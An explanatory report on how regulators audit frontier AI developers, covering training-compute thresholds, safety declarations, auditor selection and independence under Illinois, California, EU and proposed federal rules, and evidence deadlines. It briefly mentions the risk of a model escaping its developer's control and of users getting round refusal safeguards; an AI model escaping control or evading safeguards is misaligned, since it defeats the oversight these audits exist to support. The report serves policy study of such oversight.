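# Regulatory Audits of Frontier AI Developers: Verifying Compute Use and Safety Evidence

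## What developers declare and what an audit adds

In a regulatory audit, a regulator or someone working under its rules checks what a frontier AI developer has told the authorities about its models. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models with more computing power than a threshold set in law. The European Union and California already require such companies to explain how they assess and reduce certain extreme risks, including that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. These formal statements are called declarations, and most of the facts behind them are on the companies' own servers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more would not be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An audit lets someone who does not work for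 the company see those details and check the declaration for the people who rely on it.

### Training compute and who the laws cover

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Software feeds the model a batch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, then repeats the process with the next batch. This takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP. Chip makers quote operations per second, which is a speed. The two are easy to confuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington research institute, for example, defines FLOPs as a rate, although the thresholds it lists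 are totals.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. A developer runs 25,000 chips for 120 days. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and the run achieves 40 per cent of that peak, a share that engineers call utilisation. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is

25,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is just over the 10^26 threshold in Californian law. The same cluster would cross the European threshold of 10^25 in twelve days.

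Legislators want to regulate the models that could do the most harm, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. They chose compute because it can be estimated in advance from the size of the cluster and the planned length of the run. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) can therefore cover a developer that has only begun training. A high compute threshold also excludes small companies. The threshold in most of the US state bills comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which, according to CSIS, also gave the negotiators of the EU AI Act a benchmark.

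Compute is only a proxy for danger. When Governor Newsom of California vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. EU law partly addresses this problem by letting the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, designate models below the compute threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would, as introduced, let an official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a small but dangerous model would remain outside the law until Congress acted.

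CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for three models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. Epoch works from outside the companies, so its list can miss any model whose developer publishes too little to support an estimate. A regulator relying only on such a list could not be sure which companies its law covers.

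Most of the laws add a financial test, so that the heaviest duties fall on the richest developers. New York's RAISE Act uses California's criteria, and the law Illinois passed in July 2026 uses nearly the same ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). One federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses cost and revenue instead of a count of operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes.

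| Law or bill | Compute line | What else decides coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The AI Office can designate a smaller model, or waive the duties for a larger one |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Stricter duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP | Two higher tiers, measured over 36 months: revenue above $50 million with at least $1 billion of AI spending, and revenue above $5 billion with at least $10 billion |
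| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | None | Training cost above $100 million at US cloud prices, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year |

### Declaring a number and declaring that a model is safe

Some declarations state how much compute a run used, on which clusters, and between which dates. Others make claims about safety. A developer may report a test result, describe a safeguard, or state that it has followed its frontier AI framework, the written rules it has adopted for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish such a framework and obey it. Kodama and Chen put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

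Some declarations are quantities, such as compute use. The developer with 25,000 chips declares 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would keep it below the American threshold. It has reported the chips and the days correctly but has assumed a utilisation of 30 per cent. An auditor can check the declaration against records made for another purpose, such as the cluster's own logs or a cloud provider's bills, without judging whether the model is dangerous. If the logs show 40 per cent, the total exceeds the threshold and the law covers the company. Separate rules determine what counts towards the total, but once those are fixed, the auditor can calculate it within a margin of error.

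Suppose the same developer declares that its new model cannot give a novice useful help towards a biological weapon, because it answered almost none of the dangerous questions in testing. An auditor could match every figure in the test report to the logs and still learn little about whether the claim is true. The model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had the knowledge and refused, in which case the claim depends on a safeguard that a determined user might get round. The testers may also have had too little time, perhaps three days when they needed a month. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how a developer can comply with the AI Act, addresses both problems. Kodama and Chen report that it recommends at least twenty business days of access before release and, where security allows, a version of the model with its guardrails mostly removed. Cloud bills cannot settle a claim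 like this, so someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and will often have to run new tests.

The statement "we followed our framework" falls between these cases. Dates, sign-offs and meeting records can show whether the company took the steps it promised, but a company can keep every promise in a weak framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would check each year whether a developer had substantially complied with its framework. For the largest developers, a separate assessor would judge whether the framework and the measures under it were adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Records cannot settle whether a framework is adequate, because the assessor has to weigh benefit against harm.

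### What makes a check an audit

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as the work of an outside party with secure, extensive access to information that the developer does not publish. The auditor checks whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compares its systems and practices with the standards that apply to them. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that test or assess AI systems, so they have an interest in the practice they recommend. The definition is still useful because it identifies parts that an audit in any industry would need.

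An auditor measures a developer against criteria, which may be a statute, a technical standard or the developer's own framework. Without criteria, the auditor can only offer an opinion. The evidence is anything relevant to those criteria, such as test results, risk assessments, computer logs, minutes and interviews with staff. Access covers how much of this evidence the auditor sees and on what terms. The FRONTIER Act would give the hired auditor a right of access to unredacted records, personnel and systems, but the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes away. An independent auditor has no stake in the result, so the bill would bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and ban fees that depend on what the audit finds.

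An error is material if its size or kind would change the conclusion. The hypothetical developer's mistake about utilisation understated its compute by a quarter, which was material because it put the figure below the legal threshold. The same proportional mistake in a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would leave the company above the threshold either way, so an auditor might simply note it. Safety claims have no such threshold, so an auditor has to judge which failed tests or skipped steps are material.

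Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and say that the upper two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If they are right, a clean audit today still depends a good deal on the company's honesty. An audit report should therefore state the level of assurance along with the scope, methods and findings, so that readers do not mistake a narrow check for a broad one.

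People often use "audit" for neighbouring activities. In a model evaluation, testers set a model tasks and record what it does. An audit may draw on evaluations, but an evaluation alone cannot show whether the company tested the version it released, or what its own staff do with a model that it never releases. An inspection is a check of a place or an object at a given moment, such as a count of the chips in a data centre. Certification ends in a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a standard. An audit can lead to certification, but many audits end only in a report. A criminal investigation starts from a suspected offence and seeks proof that a court would accept. An audit needs no suspicion to begin, and an auditor who finds signs of a crime passes the matter on.

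### Who carries out the audit

In the European Union, the regulator does the checking itself. The AI Office can ask a developer for information and for access to evaluate its models, and companies that have not signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, can expect more of these requests. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026. That date has passed, so this is the only one of the three arrangements in force at the end of November 2026.

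Illinois will require developers to hire an outside auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

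Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess the largest developers. These developers would still need the hired auditor, because each higher tier of developer carries the duties of the tiers below, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, is not law. On 19 November, Trahan's office released an outline of a revision that would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full revised text had not appeared by 29 November. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

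California's SB 53, which is already in force, fits none of these arrangements neatly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. SB 53 does not currently require developers to hire an independent auditor. According to CSIS, they need only disclose whether they used one.

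### From declaration to referral

The order of work is much the same whoever holds the pen, though some laws leave steps out:

1. The developer files its declaration.
2. The regulator takes on the audit itself, or an outside auditor is appointed under its rules.
3. The auditor settles which evidence is due at this stage of the model's life and requests it by a stated date.
4. The auditor compares the declared compute with independent records.
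5. The auditor tests whether the safety evidence supports the developer's claims.
6. The developer sees the draft findings and replies.
7. The auditor issues the final report, with any corrective action the developer should take.
8. The auditor or regulator refers suspected violations to a body that can prosecute, fine or restrict. An urgent danger goes to that body at once, whatever step the audit has reached.

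## Choosing the auditor and protecting its independence

After a developer files its declaration, someone must appoint an auditor to check it. Auditors depend on fees, so if the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year, the auditor risks losing future income whenever it reports an unwelcome finding. It may soften its conclusions even if no one offers a bribe. The strength of this pressure depends on who can select, pay, license and dismiss the auditor. Lawmakers have divided these powers in different ways, and some of the best evidence on what works comes from a study of factory pollution in India.

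### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit from a private firm, which measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly when Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan began working with the regulator on a two-year test of a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

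The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. One group carried on as before. In the other, each factory received a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these factories, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned extra if their readings matched the back-checks. The researchers also took independent measurements at factories under the old system to measure how inaccurate those audit reports were.

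The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that had exceeded the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the terms of the job mattered more than the character of the firm. Factories in the reformed group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

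The researchers introduced the main reforms together, so the results cannot show how much each one contributed. A pollution reading is also more like a declaration of training compute than a claim that a model is safe, because an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions. A back-check of an auditor's judgement about safety evidence would be harder to interpret. The experiment's evidence about incentives still applies, because an auditor who needs the client's goodwill has the same reason to overstate a model's safety as to understate a pollution reading.

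### Illinois: the developer hires its own auditor

Illinois's SB 315 leaves the developer with nearly all the power over the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) describes the law as very similar to California's and New York's, apart from its audit provisions. The annual audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets conditions on whom the developer may hire as an auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest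 they had, describe the method, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

These conditions rule out the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace an auditor it finds too critical or keep the same firm indefinitely. The state does not license or approve auditors, and a person can leave the audit firm for a job at the developer with no waiting period. US law is stricter about financial audits. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's independent directors have had to appoint, pay and oversee its auditor, which keeps the decision away from the executives whose figures the auditor checks. The Senate's text does not specify who at the developer chooses the auditor.

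Illinois law requires developers to adopt and follow a framework starting on the same day as the audit duty, so the first auditors may have little or no record of compliance to examine. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit beforehand. A company that already follows a framework under Californian law would have a record for a trial auditor to examine.

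It is also unclear how much of the report the state will see. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the nature of each cut as far as those concerns allow. In the Senate's text, officials who ask for access to the report also get a redacted version. Yet a later section exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" those officials from freedom-of-information requests.

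The later section may only protect reports that reach the state some other way, such as when a developer volunteers one or the Attorney General obtains one in a lawsuit. Or the drafters may have expected officials to have the full text but failed to write a clause entitling them to it. The first reading fits the wording better. If it is right, a state official who doubts a clean audit may have to take legal action to see the passages that would settle the matter.

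### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a public register of auditors, and Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) creates a mark of expertise that they can apply for. Neither bill requires developers to commission an audit.

The first law, reproduced in full in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit firm registers by supplying its details, the standards it applies and a description of its procedures. It does not have to pass an examination, and the agency must state on its website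 that registration is not an endorsement.

Registered auditors then have to follow rules on independence that are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- The firm cannot audit systems or controls that it materially designed, built or ran for the client.
- It cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.
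- The firm must keep the documents behind its conclusions for at least ten years, and it cannot punish employees who report misconduct to the authorities.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the law, after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Legislators weakened this protection, and the signed law lets auditors accept a job as soon as their part in the audit ends.

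SB 813 gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its freedom from the client's control. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the fee must be at market rates and must not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation over failings that include conflicts of interest, poor documentation, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies, will advise on the standards. The engineers bring expertise the state lacks, but their inclusion also gives the companies an early say in how auditors will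 judge them.

Older versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts start any injury lawsuit by presuming that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have made a certificate worth a lot of money and given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

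Other states may follow. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on these laws, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that Virginia has directed a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for IVOs. The group expects a bill in early 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act: licensed organisations with immunity from suit

The FRONTIER Act would add a federal licence for the IVOs that assess "very large" developers, its top tier. The annual compliance audit, on terms close to those in Illinois, would also cover the next tier down, "large" developers. The remaining frontier developers would mainly have to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents.

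Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would propose corrective action and check that the developer had carried it out, and who would do the work. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, a stricter requirement than independence from a single client. An IVO could subcontract specialist work but would remain responsible for the result.

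The developer would still choose and hire its IVO from the licensed organisations. The bill leaves the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding to later regulations, and its provisions on IVOs do not prevent a developer from switching IVOs. The main protection is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if it broke its other obligations.

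An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy, and seen the developer fail to act. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, since keeping quiet to please a client would put their whole business at risk. Their reports would probably be long, because they would want every conceivable weakness on record.

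The bill would also limit lawsuits against IVOs. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury, not property losses, and only if its wilful misconduct had caused the harm. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the act and the official rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

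Such a shield has a practical reason. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, and few audit firms could survive a claim that large or buy insurance against it. But the shield also removes one of the pressures that keep financial auditors careful. The Transparency Coalition's article cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. Under the bill, a careless IVO could still lose its reputation and its licence. The civil fines in the same part of the bill apply to developers, so losing the licence would be the main official sanction for an IVO.

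The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read an IVO's unredacted report and its supporting materials on request, which is more than Illinois officials will see of an audit. The bill's provisions on the annual compliance audit have a drafting problem like the one in Illinois. One clause gives federal officials access to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of whatever it publishes with redactions.

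The bill is still a proposal. In September, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled and expected other states to copy California in the meantime.

### The European Union: the Commission appoints the expert

In the EU, the developer has no part in choosing the auditor. The European Commission can evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how the Commission must choose those experts.

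The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, the regulation's term for a developer. It must also consider earlier appointments and contracts with the provider concerned, or any other, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can appoint someone who has worked for a rival laboratory if it judges the link harmless. Each expert must make a declaration of interest, stay independent throughout the appointment and keep the provider's information secure.

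The Commission can recruit experts in several ways. It can publish a call for applications and keep a standing list of accepted applicants, whom it can later appoint without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly, or hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. The standing list makes appointments faster, which matters because a new selection could take longer than the useful life of the model under examination.

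A provider that doubts an expert's independence or competence can send the Commission reasoned objections, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the legal criteria, if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. These thresholds make it hard for a company to remove a critical expert by complaining. They also require a lot of trust in the Commission, which hires the expert, judges the expert's independence and will use the findings.

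### Voluntary promises

Some developers have promised outside scrutiny without waiting for a law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord morally binding (*'Robust Internal Control'*, NDTV Profit, 2026), but no court can enforce it.

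Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to doing so and that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator working alongside the developer's staff can watch them make decisions, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct those decisions from documents. This is an advantage when a company releases models every few weeks.

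Embedding evaluators in a company can also weaken their independence. People who share an office with a team for months tend to adopt its assumptions, and the company can end a voluntary placement when the findings become awkward. How much an outsider should rely on an embedded evaluator depends on who employs the evaluator, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can report a danger to a regulator without asking permission. The company controls all three if the placement rests only on its own promise.

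### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | State register from 2029; IVO status optional | Developer; the state can remove an auditor from the register |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer |
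| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer, under rules still to come | Department of Commerce | Developer; Commerce can revoke the licence |
| EU independent expert | Commission | Commission, as the client | Nobody, though the Commission may keep a list | Commission |
| White House accord and embedded evaluators | Developer | No legal rule | Nobody | Developer |

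None of these arrangements assigns auditors at random. The European one comes closest to the Gujarat reforms, because the regulator chooses the expert and the expert owes the developer nothing, but it has no routine back-checks. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to having them, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Such an order would deter less than Gujarat's back-checks, though, because an official would issue it only when something already looked wrong, while auditors in Gujarat knew that the engineers might arrive at any of their sites. The bill would also let the same IVO carry out the extra assessment.

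Illinois has adopted none of the Gujarat reforms, but it bans fees that depend on the result, which removes one direct incentive to mislead. California hasn't adopted them either, though its requirement to keep documents for ten years would at least allow someone to retrace an auditor's reasoning later. The voluntary promises let developers choose their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

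Random assignment would be harder with a handful of developers than with hundreds of factories, but it does not need large numbers. If there were three qualified firms and an official picked one at random each year, no firm could improve its chance of next year's work by pleasing this year's client. The developer would have to give several firms secure access over time, and each new firm would need weeks to learn the developer's systems. Central payment is easier, because a state could collect the fee from the developer and pass it to the auditor without changing anything else in the law.

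### When the company's own staff do the checking

Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a regulator may be tempted to let those people do some of its checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company's employees could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing continued to pay and manage them. Before that, the FAA had appointed such delegates individually and dealt with them more directly.

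Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Its new software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in its final report on *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew of the result but did not tell the FAA.

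The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the delegates who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The delegates had the necessary expertise but no safe way to use it against their employer's interests, and the FAA had too few specialists of its own to notice what they left out.

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, defended delegation at a Senate hearing in March 2019, saying that bringing the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system when it reformed aircraft certification in 2020, but required the FAA to approve individual delegates and prohibited companies from interfering with them. An AI regulator that relies on embedded evaluators or on a developer's own testers could adopt both rules at little cost. It would also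 need enough experts of its own to recognise when a test is missing.

### The case against mandatory audits

Opponents have argued that governments are requiring audits before there are standards for conducting them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association says Illinois has mandated audits that do not yet have a standard method, a recognised class of auditors or agreed rules of evidence, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against an early version of AB 1405. Its representative told legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reports.

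This objection has force because Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and frontier AI has nothing equivalent to the standards accountants have spent decades developing. Supporters reply that the profession will not develop until someone has to buy its services. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supported both Californian bills, called them a durable framework for safety and accountability. California's approach answers the objection better than Illinois's, since the state will write its criteria for IVOs before anyone has to rely on them, while developers in Illinois must hire an auditor in 2028 even if no good one is available.

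Because IVOs may be scarce, the FRONTIER Act would not require developers to retain one until at least a year after Commerce first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on the work. Since a single licensed IVO would be enough to trigger this duty, every very large developer might depend on the same organisation, and Commerce would find it hard to revoke its licence without halting the whole system. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. A separate problem is that auditors may not be able to keep pace with the release of new models.

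Audits also cost money, but the developers concerned can probably afford them. The Illinois duty begins at $500 million of annual revenue, so a hypothetical $5 million audit would cost the smallest covered company at most 1 per cent of its revenue. Duplication is a more serious complaint, because a developer could face separate audits in Illinois, at federal level and perhaps in other states. The Illinois Senate's text addresses this by letting a developer comply through a federal regime that officials have designated as equivalent, provided that regime includes audits at least as strict.

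Registration fees may burden smaller audit firms more. A California Legislature analysis of AB 1405 as it stood in July 2025 estimated that the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The signed law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs from registration fees. If fifty auditors split $5 million equally, each would owe $100,000 a year, an amount that might put a small team of specialists out of business but would barely affect a global accounting firm. The software industry's trade group, the Business Software Alliance (2025), was among the bill's opponents that summer.

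The Gujarat results most directly support the objection about capture, where auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Having few clients increases that risk. An audit firm that worked for six developers at equal fees would get about 17 per cent of its income from each. Under EU law on financial audits, a firm that gets more than 15 per cent of its income from one bank or listed company for three years running must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. None of the American AI measures sets a comparable threshold.

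Strict independence rules would reduce this danger but shrink the supply of auditors, because many people who can test a frontier model have recently worked for a company that makes one. California's rule is a reasonable compromise because it bars former employees from auditing the subjects they handled for the client but lets them audit the rest. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of independence from the entire industry could exclude some of the best candidates, depending on how the regulations define independence.

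Critics also fear that a clean report will reassure the public more than it should. An Illinois auditor will report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, and readers could easily take a finding of compliance to mean that the developer's models are safe. California requires registered auditors to describe what they did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require IVOs to disclose limits on their access. The Illinois Senate's text requires a description of the audit's method and the information the auditor reviewed, but does not separately require a list of what the auditor could not see.

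## Deciding which evidence is due at each stage

Before training, a developer has only plans and estimates to show an auditor. Once the model is finished, the developer has test results, but it has also paid for the training and may have announced a release date, so any change is harder to make. A good schedule makes each piece of evidence due when it is reliable enough to use and early enough for someone to act on it.

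The rules in Europe, California and New York together cover most of the schedule, though no single AI law sets out all of it. The European entries in the table below come from Article 52 of the AI Act and the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose signatories accept fixed deadlines. The Code's main document is the Model Report, in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The Californian entries come from *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Kodama and Chen describe it as close to the Californian law, but with faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks.

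| Stage | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No separate filing | No filing under SB 53 |
| On crossing the compute threshold, or expecting to | Notice to the Commission within two weeks. Framework final within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release, and open to the AI Office within five business days of becoming final | No notice under SB 53 |
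| Before internal use | No separate filing | Nothing beforehand. SB 53 requires summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Before release | Model Report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report | SB 53: public transparency report by the release date |
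| After a substantial modification | Updated Model Report complete before the changed model goes on the market, and open to the AI Office within five business days of becoming final | SB 53: new transparency report by the release date of the modified version |
| After an incident | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York: 72 hours |
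| Periodically | Updated Model Report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions. Framework assessment at least every 12 months | SB 53: yearly framework review. Material changes published within 30 days |

A developer that has not signed the Code must still notify the Commission and report serious incidents without undue delay, but it has not accepted the Code's fixed deadlines.

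### Before and during training

The two weeks for the European notice start when a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the text of the Act in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The hypothetical developer with 25,000 chips would cross the European threshold on about the twelfth day of its 120-day run. If the deadline ran only from that day, the Commission might hear nothing until day 26. The second condition should start the two weeks much earlier, because a developer that reserves 25,000 chips for four months has planned the run. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's own explanation, says that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing resources in advance.

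*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, examines when a developer can be said to know how much compute a training run will use. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has a rough idea of the model's size and the most compute it could use. One to three months before, it has a design and a preliminary training plan. Small trial runs two to six weeks before training make the estimate more reliable. Between two weeks and a few days before the start, the developer settles the configuration and commits the chips. The study recommends notification at this last stage because the estimate is good and the developer has not yet used most of the compute.

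Even then, the notice may arrive after training has begun. A developer that commits its chips ten days before training starts and takes the full two weeks to notify will give notice on the fourth day of the run.

The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest including the cluster's specifications and expected utilisation, the method and assumptions behind the estimate, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timetable. A regulator can use these to repeat the calculation once the law has settled which operations count.

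Nobody can test a model at this stage, so evidence about its safety is limited. Article 52 lets a developer argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Erben and colleagues point out that this is hard to show before the model exists, although the developer can compare it with earlier ones. They also mention a more informative exercise, in which the developer predicts how the finished model will perform on certain tests. If the predictions are badly wrong, the regulator has reason to doubt the developer's other assurances about how the model will behave.

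A regulator can still influence almost everything at this stage. It could ask the developer to stop and test at certain points, or to improve security before the weights are worth stealing. Under the Code, the AI Office should see a new signatory's framework within about five weeks of the notice. Erben and colleagues estimate that training typically takes two to six months, so the office could object to a weak framework during the run. Signatories must also carry out lighter tests during development, at points they choose, such as after a set amount of compute. They don't have to send each set of results to the AI Office, but it can ask for them.

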